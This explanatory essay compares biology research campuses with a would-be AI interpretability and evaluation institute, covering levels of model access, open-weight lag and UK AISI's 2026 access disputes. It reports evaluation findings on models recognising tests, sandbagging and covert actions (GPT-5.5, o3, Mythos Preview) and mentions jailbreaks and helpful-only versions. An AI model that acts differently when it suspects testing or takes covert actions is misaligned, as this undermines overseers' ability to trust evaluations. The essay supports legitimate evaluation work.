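# Why an AI interpretability or evaluation institute cannot simply copy a biology research campus

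## What a biology research campus offers and what an AI institute would study

A research campus is a standalone institute that pays for its scientists' work from its own funds and gives them shared facilities on one site. Philanthropists have built several for biology in the United States since 2000, including the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, the Allen Institute in Seattle and the Arc Institute in Palo Alto, California. Donors who want to spend large sums on AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, often use these campuses as a template for an institute that would study interpretability, evaluation or both. Interpretability is research into what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Here, "AI institute" means a philanthropically funded institute for this research,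 not one of the government bodies that also test models.

### How the campuses work

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large medical research charity, founded the Janelia research campus because its leaders thought academic life kept good people from solving technical problems. HHMI already paid some 300 scientists at universities and research institutions around the country. Gerald Rubin, Janelia's first director, and Erin O'Shea, then HHMI's president, give an insiders' account of the problem in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019). They describe assistant professors who give up experiments almost as soon as they have a laboratory, because grant writing, teaching and management take up their time. According to Janelia's own history, the planners studied Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, and copied what the two had in common.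 The campus opened in 2006. Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* put the building cost at $500 million and the annual budget at $80 million.

Rubin capped groups at six because, he told the magazine, people have meaningful dealings with only about 20 others, so a group of 20 has no need to talk to anyone outside it. Group leaders do experiments themselves. HHMI pays for all the research, and Janelia takes no government grants. A new group leader gets money for two lab members and can use shared facilities, where expert staff design instruments, write software, breed genetically altered animals and run electron microscopes. Rubin and O'Shea estimate that this is equivalent to a group of five at a university. In 2019 the campus had more than 350 scientists. The 41 laboratories had 190 members besides their leaders, which leaves over a hundred scientists for the shared facilities and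 project teams.

The founders added project teams after they found that small labs could invent tools but often could not scale them up. A project team takes a prototype from one lab and turns it into a tool that people outside the lab can use. The best example is GCaMP, a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside a nerve cell, as happens when the cell fires, so a microscope can show which cells are active. Neuroscientists use these sensors, but the team that develops them consists largely of protein engineers and people who run tests in bulk. By 2019, other scientists had cited the three main GCaMP papers more than 3,600 times, and Addgene, a repository that ships plasmids (rings of DNA that carry genes into cells), had sent out over 4,800 copies of plasmids containing GCaMP.

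Other Janelia tools spread as widely. Rubin and O'Shea count more than 5,600 samples of fluorescent dye sent to over 900 laboratories. A stock centre in Bloomington, Indiana, supplied 1,500 laboratories with Janelia's fruit fly lines, in which a researcher can switch on a chosen gene in chosen cells. Addgene shipped the plasmids that go with them over 2,700 times. These shipment figures, gathered by the people who ran Janelia, show that other scientists wanted the tools. Rubin and O'Shea thought it would take another decade to see how much the tools mattered.

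The Allen Institute, by contrast, uses teams far too large for Rubin's rule. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2003 with $100 million in seed money, and its first product was an atlas of where each gene is active in the mouse brain. Drug Discovery News reported that the atlas took three years, $41 million and a team of more than 80, who processed over a quarter of a million microscope slides and covered more than 21,000 genes. That comes to roughly $2,000 a gene. The atlas was free for anyone to use from launch. David Anderson, a Caltech biologist on the institute's scientific advisory board, said that a student would previously have spent years prospecting before starting on a real question, and that individual laboratories should not be doing this kind of work.

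The institute has kept to that approach. Its current programmes, which it calls accelerators, run projects with defined outcomes and release the results to everyone. Rui Costa, its chief executive, told GeekWire in 2023 that its interdisciplinary teams stay on a project for 10 to 15 years, and that outside scientists had published more papers from its data than its own staff had. Jeff Carroll, a recent recruit, studied Huntington's disease in mice at the University of Washington. He said in Texas Public Radio's *We finally know enough about how the brain breaks to focus on ...* (2026) that the institute attracted him because a team of five, six or even ten people can hardly do research on the scale he needs. The programme he joined has $400 million, committed over 14 years according to GeekWire. Some of that money comes from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's funder of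 medical research, so the Allen Institute is less strict than Janelia about relying only on private funds.

Arc, founded in 2021, falls somewhere between the two. In its founding statement, it promised to fund investigators' salaries, staff and projects for renewable eight-year terms, in laboratories that would grow to 10 to 20 people. The funding is tied to the investigator, so one who decides after a month that a project is hopeless can drop it without asking anyone, as one of the founders explained in Freethink's *How Arc Institute is bringing science into the century of biology*. According to the article, the institute had more than $650 million in backing. Arc now lists 14 investigator laboratories and over 400 people.

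Five technology centres operate alongside the laboratories. They cover genome engineering, the large-scale measurement of molecules in cells, cellular models, mammalian models and computation. Arc Institute's *Technologies drive scientific progress* describes a plan for each centre to have a senior director with a research budget and 10 to 20 scientists. They would invent tools and also compare and refine existing ones, which university labs often cannot get funding to do. Some centres contain a service unit, such as a sequencing facility, that handles routine orders separately from development. The centres now work mainly on two institute-wide initiatives, a computer model of the cell and a search for treatments for Alzheimer's disease, so not everyone in the building has the investigators' freedom.

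One product of the first initiative is a free atlas of measurements from over 300 million cells, which Arc opened in February 2025. Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025) describes the atlas's two parts. The company Tahoe made the first, which records how 100 million cancer cells responded to drugs. For the second, Arc used AI agents to find data in public repositories and put them into a standard form.

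### What the AI researchers would do all week

An AI model of this kind is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter and inspect the model. The company that trains the model (the developer) usually saves copies during training, called checkpoints. A researcher who has several checkpoints can look for the stage of training at which an ability appeared.

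The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of release practices, from keeping a model's weights completely private to letting anyone download them, as with open-weight models. Scientists need somewhat more than the weights. The definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model), a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, usually belong to companies that keep the weights private, and some are not yet publicly available.

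What an institute can study in a closed model depends on the access that the developer grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels. Black-box access lets researchers only send a model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. White-box access lets them inspect or change the model's weights and internal activity, including by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word.

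An interpretability researcher spends much of the week running one model repeatedly and recording its internal activity. For example, to find where a model represents the country when it completes the sentence "The capital of France is", the researcher runs that sentence and the same sentence about Italy, and stores the activity from the France run at every layer, or stage of the computation. The researcher then runs the Italy sentence again, but replaces the activity at one layer, at the position of the country's name, with the stored activity from the France run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the activity at that layer and position carries the information that decides the answer.

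A simple measure is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". In a made-up example, the difference is +4 in the French run and −4 in the Italian one. If the swap at an early layer moves the Italian run to +3, it has recovered (3 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)), or seven eighths, of the gap. If the same swap at a late layer moves it to −3, it has recovered one eighth, and a likely reason is that the model has already copied the country's identity to the end of the sentence. This method is called activation patching. The rest of the week goes to repeating the test at other layers and positions and with other countries, since a result from one pair of sentences may be an accident. All of this work requires white-box access, and studying when the model learned the capitals would also require checkpoints.

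Evaluators can do much of their work from outside. For example, to test whether a model can repair security flaws, an evaluator writes 50 small programs with one planted flaw in each, puts them on a sealed-off computer, gives the model tools to read and edit code, and has a script check whether each flaw is gone and the program still works. The model passes 30. The evaluator reads the records of the 20 failures and finds that the test computer crashed in six and the model refused the task in four. After the evaluator fixes the crashes, the model passes four of those six, which raises its score from 60% to 68%. With only 50 tasks, the score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so comparing the model with another calls for more tasks.

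The four refusals are harder to deal with, because they don't show whether the model could have done the job. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a dangerous ability that testing fails to detect, and they observe that the safeguards on a public product can hide what a model is capable of. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using a version of the model that does not refuse, but only the developer can supply one for a closed model. Evaluators also have little time. According to the same paper, Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The crash, the repair and the second run would all have had to happen within that week.

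### The example institute and four assumptions

An invented institute with 150 staff and $100 million a year makes the planning questions more concrete. Interpretability and evaluation each get 75 people and $50 million. The budget comes to about $667,000 per staff member, which has to cover all costs, including salaries, premises and computing. The annual total is generous but within the range of the real campuses. It is somewhat above Janelia's budget at its opening, without adjusting for inflation, and Arc's reported backing would fund the institute for about six and a half years.

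A donor who copied the biology campuses would put the 150 people on one site, offer them long appointments, install shared equipment and have them give their results away. This plan assumes that the scientists control what they study, that they are allowed to publish, that a research question stays worthwhile for years, and that shared equipment keeps its value. Each assumption is examined below.

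Biologists take for granted that they control what they study. A Janelia scientist who needs a fly with an altered gene can have one bred, and no company can withdraw it. The example institute would have the same control over open-weight models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced of these only several months behind the closed frontier. For the question about capitals, an older model is enough. The institute's evaluation work has a bigger problem, because testing an open model cannot settle whether a more capable closed one is dangerous. Developers sometimes publish details about their closed models, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that in practice such details generally leave the main obstacles to reliable inference in place. Biology also depends on companies to some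 extent. A company made a large part of Arc's atlas, although it released the data openly.

All three campuses treat free distribution as their main purpose. They also have commercial interests: Janelia licenses its microscopes, and Arc Institute's *The Arc Model* provides for spin-out companies with a streamlined licensing process. But the institute that made the discovery sets the terms, whereas an evaluator who tests an unreleased model works with the developer's confidential information. Charnock and colleagues include non-disclosure agreements among the safeguards a developer can ask for, and such an agreement can give the developer a say over what the evaluator reports.

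The long appointments make sense if the research question will still be a good one when they end. Rubin wanted problems that might need 15 or 20 years, and Janelia later set 15 years as the term for a research area. The Allen Institute and its partners spent eight years mapping the wiring of one part of the mouse brain, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. Mouse brains did not change during that time, but AI models change so quickly that a researcher who spent eight years mapping one would finish with a detailed description of a model people had long since stopped using. There is more reason to hope that the researcher's methods would still be useful for studying newer models.

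Janelia's building shows the assumption about equipment most clearly. HHMI designed it before choosing the research topics, with benches that staff can rearrange and a hall big enough for a tractor-trailer. Rubin and O'Shea expected the shared facilities to serve each new research area with some adaptation. At an AI institute the costly shared resource is compute, meaning processor time for training, running or studying models, whether the institute owns the machines, rents them or pays a developer for use of a model. Arc also needs compute because it trains AI models on genomes, but computation is only one of its five technology centres, and the other four work with cells, molecules and animals. The example institute doesn't have that range of facilities. If it spends heavily on its own processors, it can run any open-weight model that fits on them, but they don't give it access to the weights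 of a closed model, which stay on the developer's servers.

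## Sorting research projects by the model access they need

Researchers may need several things from a developer before they can start a project. Charnock and colleagues divide these into access to the model, information about it and time to work with it, and they think one can seldom replace another. For example, an evaluator who can only read a model's outputs will find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, even with a full account of the training data.

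The paper combines the three into access levels. Level 1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, level 2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and level 3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. The levels help evaluators and developers communicate, but they are too coarse for sorting projects. Level 1, for example, already includes things that ordinary customers don't get, such as a version of the model that never refuses. A finer scale has seven steps: the public product, raw reasoning text, versions without safeguards, fine-tuning, weights and internal activity, training checkpoints and data, and the company's records and staff.

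A planner also has to know how much risk each level of access poses to the developer, because that decides how hard it will be to get. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, gives the most detailed account. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates each type of access as a low, medium or high risk for several dangers, including theft of the model, tampering and stolen passwords. "High" means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. The ratings draw on published research and on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and the authors call them indicative. Some of the dangers are still hypothetical. Google, itself a developer, supported the project.

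### What each step answers and what it risks

Any paying customer has black-box access to a released model through its API (application programming interface). This is enough to measure how well the model does a job, how often it fails and whether a competitor's model does better, but it comes too late to influence the decision to release the model. Hurel and colleagues put it among the least risky kinds of access overall, but they rate the risk of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, as high. They rate the risk of theft as medium, because a competitor can train its own model on a large collection of outputs. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. A developer already runs these risks with every customer, so giving an institute the same access adds little risk.

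Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers may see only a summary. The full reasoning can change how a result should be interpreted. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested the company's GPT-5.5 model for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo implied to the model that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both sets of questions. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none of the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

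To find out whether the suspicion changed what the model did, researchers have to edit the reasoning, not just read it, and let the model continue from there. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports doing this with o3, an older OpenAI model. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In both cases the model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned a test, though the sizes of the two changes are hard to compare because the starting rates are far apart.

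The developer's worry about reasoning text is again that a competitor could train on it. OpenAI says it has nevertheless given Apollo and METR, another evaluation organisation, reasoning text for evaluations of its models since GPT-5.

Testing a version without safeguards would show whether the model could have handled the four cases it refused in the test of 50 planted security flaws. Developers train a model to refuse some requests and run filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. For an evaluator, a developer can switch off the filters and can also supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. However, a dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one could leak a method for getting past the filters.

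European rules may push developers to give this much access. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least level 1 access for frontier models, though they admit that others could read it differently. Level 1 includes helpful-only versions, reasoning text and 20 business days of testing.

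Fine-tuning helps an evaluator tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't show it. Suppose a model fails every task in some dangerous field, then passes half of them after the evaluator fine-tunes it on 200 solved examples of other tasks in the field. The model probably had most of the ability already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it the whole subject.

At about the same level of trust, a developer may share the model's next-word probabilities, which save a great deal of work when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing "Sure" at least once, because 1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95. An evaluator who has the probabilities can read 0.0001 off a single run. This works only if the first word determines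 whether the model goes on to comply. Sharing the probabilities also has a drawback for the developer, because outsiders can use them to work out the model's size and architecture.

The two papers rate the danger of fine-tuning differently. Charnock and colleagues include it in level 2, which they consider clearly feasible for developers today and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues classify it as writing to the model's internals, the riskiest type of access in their matrix, with high ratings for tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use and lingering access. The risk depends largely on which copy of the model the evaluator alters. If the developer fine-tunes a separate copy on its own servers and deletes it afterwards, the evaluator can't plant anything in the public product, though the altered copy may still do harm while it exists. Developers have already accepted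 a version of this risk by letting customers fine-tune some commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Researchers with access to a model's weights and internal activity can look for things that the model represents without writing them down. Activation patching and probes both need this access. To build a probe for whether a model recognises a test, a researcher collects prompts that look like tests and similar ones that don't, records the model's activity for both, and trains a small classifier to distinguish them. Anthropic used probes of this kind on its Mythos Preview model, together with a tool that turns activity into words. Apollo Research reports that the model showed awareness of a test in its written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, and without writing it down at a rate of 6.5%. The second figure is less certain because a probe can pick up something that merely tends to accompany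 tests. Anthropic found stronger evidence when it suppressed the relevant activity in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

Apollo proposes that developers also let outside evaluators suppress test awareness, through a remote connection, and give them whatever access the company's own evaluators used unless the company can justify the difference. Apollo tests models for developers and would benefit from the change, but much of the evidence it cites comes from Anthropic, which had no need to argue for outside access.

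In the matrix, reading a model's internals is rated a high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. In the best-known accident, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the complete weights turned up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A developer can avoid a repeat by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers run their experiments remotely or on site. But Charnock and colleagues, who worked from public information, wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. The interpretability half of the example institute should therefore not plan on getting it.

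Training checkpoints show when an ability or habit appeared, and the training data may show which documents taught it. Researchers can also check whether a test's questions were in the training data. If they were, a high score may only reflect memory. Charnock and colleagues treat a checkpoint that an evaluator can only question as black-box access, but an interpretability researcher also needs its weights. Training data is among the hardest things to get because it would show a competitor how to build a similar model. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than the outline they expect at level 1, which covers things like the topics left out.

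Some questions are about the company, such as whether its own tests contradicted outside ones, which employees can switch off a safeguard, how much of its research AI agents carry out, and who checks the agents' work. Answering these requires access to company records and staff. That access can be very limited. For example, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full internal reports would let an evaluator look for mistakes in the company's own testing, but if they leaked, attackers would have a list of known weaknesses. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A developer might grant access to records and staff but refuse to share weights, so a planner shouldn't assume that each level of access includes the ones below it.

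### How far open-weight models can replace closed ones

There is a good argument that an institute can skip most of these negotiations by downloading the best open-weight model. It can then read the model's full reasoning text, train away its refusals, and record or alter any of its internal activity. If open models are nearly as capable as closed ones, little of scientific interest would seem to require a company's permission.

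Two organisations have measured how closely open-weight models match the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, combines scores from many tests into one index. In May 2026, for each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. To allow for noise in the scores, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of its data. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, a rule that favours open models. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

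The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI models released more than eight months apart. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months. Epoch thinks its method tends to understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their makers focus more on public tests, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

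*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers only hacking skills and reports a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute gives this second comparison less weight because it rests on fewer tests.

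The gap in hacking skills between open and closed models had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute found in earlier tests of open models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 only matched closed models from before April 2026, when two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has recorded. The institute does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

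The newer evidence is mixed. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July with open weights due to follow, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that it did better than GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A planner could reasonably assume a general lag of four to seven months and treat the lag in hacking as uncertain.

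A lag of this length does not matter for the question about capitals, but it defeats the purpose of a study meant to inform the release of a new closed model, because the public will have been using that model for months before an open equivalent exists. Two models with the same test scores may also differ in how often they deceive, because the tests measure what models can do and the developers trained the models differently.

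However short the lag becomes, an institute cannot learn what a company's unreleased model does by studying open-weight models. Epoch's data include one such unreleased model, a Google DeepMind mathematics system marked "unreleased", with no score. Studying open-weight models also doesn't reveal which documents went into a closed model or how the company uses AI internally, such as which systems its agents can reach and whether employees review what the agents do.

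### Repeating a result from inside Anthropic

A recent interpretability result shows what outsiders can and cannot do with open weights. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied its Claude models. They compare part of a model's internal activity to a "global workspace". According to global workspace theory, the brain handles most information automatically and makes a small part of it widely available for speech and deliberate thought.

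To find the equivalent in a language model, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that it picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring the average effect of internal activity on later output across many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each giving the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. Here the inputs are the numbers that make up one layer's activity, and the outputs are the model's scores for words it might later produce.

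A made-up example shows why the averaging matters. In three contexts, a small increase in one pattern of activity changes the score for "spider" by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9, which averages 1.0, and the score for "eight" by 1.5, −1.4 and −0.1, which averages zero. Because the lens uses these averages, its output when the pattern appears in a new context includes "spider" but not "eight", even if the model never writes either word.

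Calculating these slopes takes more than a model's outputs, but anyone can do it with open weights because the method doesn't depend on anything specific to Claude. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. An institute could go much further by applying the lens to several families of open models, checking whether the reportable concepts appear in a band of middle layers, as Anthropic found, and removing those concepts to see whether the models' reasoning suffers.

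An outsider could not check the claim about Claude directly. Finding the effect in five unrelated open models would be good evidence that it is general. If the effect did not appear in them, the original finding might be mistaken or Claude might be different, and the outsider could not tell which.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) influenced the original work without access to the weights. They based their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, on several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, when the company was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Contact with staff can therefore be scientifically useful by itself, although in this case the company chose whom to talk to. Anthropic had invited the comments, as it says in its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace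 in Language Models*.

### Biologists depend on others too

Biologists are less independent than their work with fruit flies suggests. Laboratories can breed flies and pass them on, but a hospital or tissue bank decides who gets patient samples, an ethics committee limits their use to what the patients agreed to, and a piece of tumour eventually runs out. Biologists also depend on instrument makers. A DNA sequencer may work only with its manufacturer's chemicals, and the manufacturer may keep parts of the software secret.

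Even materials that multiply easily often come with a material transfer agreement, a contract in which the recipient accepts limits on how to use the material and whether to share it. Some agreements also let the provider read a paper before publication or claim rights in later inventions. One famous dispute was over the OncoMouse, which Harvard scientists had engineered to develop cancer. Any competent laboratory could breed the mouse, but DuPont, which held the exclusive licence, restricted how researchers could breed and share it and wanted a share in products that came out of the research. The National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms for academic scientists only around the end of the 1990s.

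Biologists also need other people's consent, but they have two advantages. A scientist who signs for a tissue sample can stain, slice or sequence it in the lab within the terms of the contract, whereas the user of a closed model never holds the model. Biologists also usually have more than one possible supplier. If one hospital refuses, another may treat patients with the same disease, but only one company can grant access to a particular frontier model. The closest parallel in biology is probably an experimental drug that only its manufacturer can supply.

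### Ten projects for the example institute

Suppose the example institute is considering ten projects, five in interpretability and five in evaluation. The table lists the minimum level of model access each project needs.

| Project | Half | Lowest access needed | Company's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the Jacobian lens on five families of open models | Interpretability | Weights and activity of open models | None |
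| Build free software for activation patching | Interpretability | Weights and activity of open models | None |
| Find when a small model learns the capitals of countries | Interpretability | Open checkpoints | None |
| Measure how much fine-tuning removes an open model's refusals | Evaluation | Fine-tuning of open models | None |
| Compare released models at repairing security flaws | Evaluation | Public API | Customer account |
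| Find how often a new closed model writes that it suspects a test | Evaluation | Raw reasoning text | Needed |
| Find the most an unreleased model can do in a cyberattack | Evaluation | Version without safeguards | Needed |
| Check whether a closed model recognises tests without writing so | Interpretability | Internal activity | Needed |
| Trace a closed model's flattery of users to its training documents | Interpretability | Training data | Needed |
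| Learn whether a developer's staff review the work of its AI agents | Evaluation | Records and staff | Needed |

Four of the ten projects need no company's consent beyond a published licence. The institute should read that licence, since Epoch classifies some open-weight models as "restricted use". The project on capitals needs more than weights, but EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Pythia models with checkpoints and training data for such studies. A fifth project needs only a customer account, but the developer can close the account or retire the model.

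If the projects are equal in size, each has 15 people and $10 million a year. Sixty people then work on projects that need nobody's permission, 15 compare released models, and the other 75 people and $50 million depend on agreements with developers. Evaluation depends on these agreements more than interpretability does. Of the 75 interpretability staff, 45 could begin at once on open models, compared with 15 of the 75 evaluation staff. The 15 evaluation staff who compare released models could also begin, using the public API.

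A donor who dislikes these numbers can change some of them by changing the research questions. For example, finding out whether a particular closed model recognises tests without writing that it does requires the company's help. Asking whether language models can do this at all would remove that requirement and free another 15 people. The institute would then learn something about models in general but could only guess about the closed model. The cyberattack project can't be changed this way, because its purpose is to test a particular model before release.

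## Protecting the work against loss of access

Half of the example institute's projects need a developer's agreement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on such agreements, and it had trouble with them in autumn 2026 despite being in a stronger position than any new private institute would be. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's government backing at £360 million, somewhat under $500 million. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million for the year. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, AISI was the only non-US government body that got to test it.

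### AISI's autumn of 2026

Anthropic released a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September. AISI had not tested it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the Financial Times, which broke the story, called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the main fact in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

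On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an unnamed senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to review the models first because they came from American companies. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House didn't reply.

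The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The administration and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express points out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that AISI would be able to test the new models.

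So officials have said on the record that AISI missed one model and that it was testing current ones by mid-October. The evidence for the White House request comes from anonymous officials, though they are from two governments. The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter. Narayan didn't mention Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 41 days when he spoke.

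AISI continued its work, and in December it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had run without the usual safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Even a well-funded state body with three years of experience needed permission for access. According to the Telegraph, a minister also lobbied for the reversal, and a private institute would not have a minister to do that.

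Some people saw the affair as the start of a long decline. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, wrote that any British strategy which relied on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious". The milder view was that Anthropic had made one decision about one model. The October announcement supports that view for now, but an earlier episode shows that an interruption can be much worse.

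On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Negotiations over the next 18 days partly restored access. An institute with only a paid account would have lost these models too.

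Being based in the United States might have helped an institute keep access in September. METR, which is based in California, lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September, the day the model came out. A US base would have helped less in June, because the order applied to foreign nationals inside the country. An institute that recruits internationally could find that only some of a team are allowed to use a model.

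### When the access is too short

An evaluator can also have too little time even if it keeps its access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects what evaluators and developers have published about test periods. The list may not be typical, because miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked it, and many developers publish no test period. Four of the entries follow, with the number of weekdays calculated from the dates where the source doesn't give it.

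| Model | Evaluator | Test period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | About 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | Three working days | 3 |

METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on the evaluation. It concentrated on whether the model could carry out three kinds of threat. It did not assess GPT-5's alignment (whether the model's aims match what its developers intend) or risks such as misuse and persuasion, so its report is not a general finding that GPT-5 was safe. Because METR chose that scope, lack of time may not explain every gap.

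METR could build on its earlier work when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. This task length is called the model's time horizon. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because it believed that OpenAI had not changed the architecture or training incentives in ways that affected the risk. A two-week evaluation would have been a much weaker basis for judging a model built in a new way.

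GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of an evaluator being unable to check something in time. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions for eight days. AISI tested the safeguards against hacking requests, and its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a whole range of requests. OpenAI then said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to verify that the final version of the safeguards worked. The fix may well have been good, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it was.

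An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need a lot of time to develop the right experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Declining was more honest than rushing a report, but it left the people deciding on the release without Apollo's opinion.

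Suppose the cyberattack project on the example institute's list takes 20 working days: two to connect the new model to the team's test computers, five to run the attacks, four to read the failed attempts, five to repair the tests and run them again, and four to write up the results. If the team had six days, as SecureBio did, it would run out of time a day before it finished the first runs. It could save the first two days by rehearsing on an open-weight model, and would then have one day to read the failed attempts.

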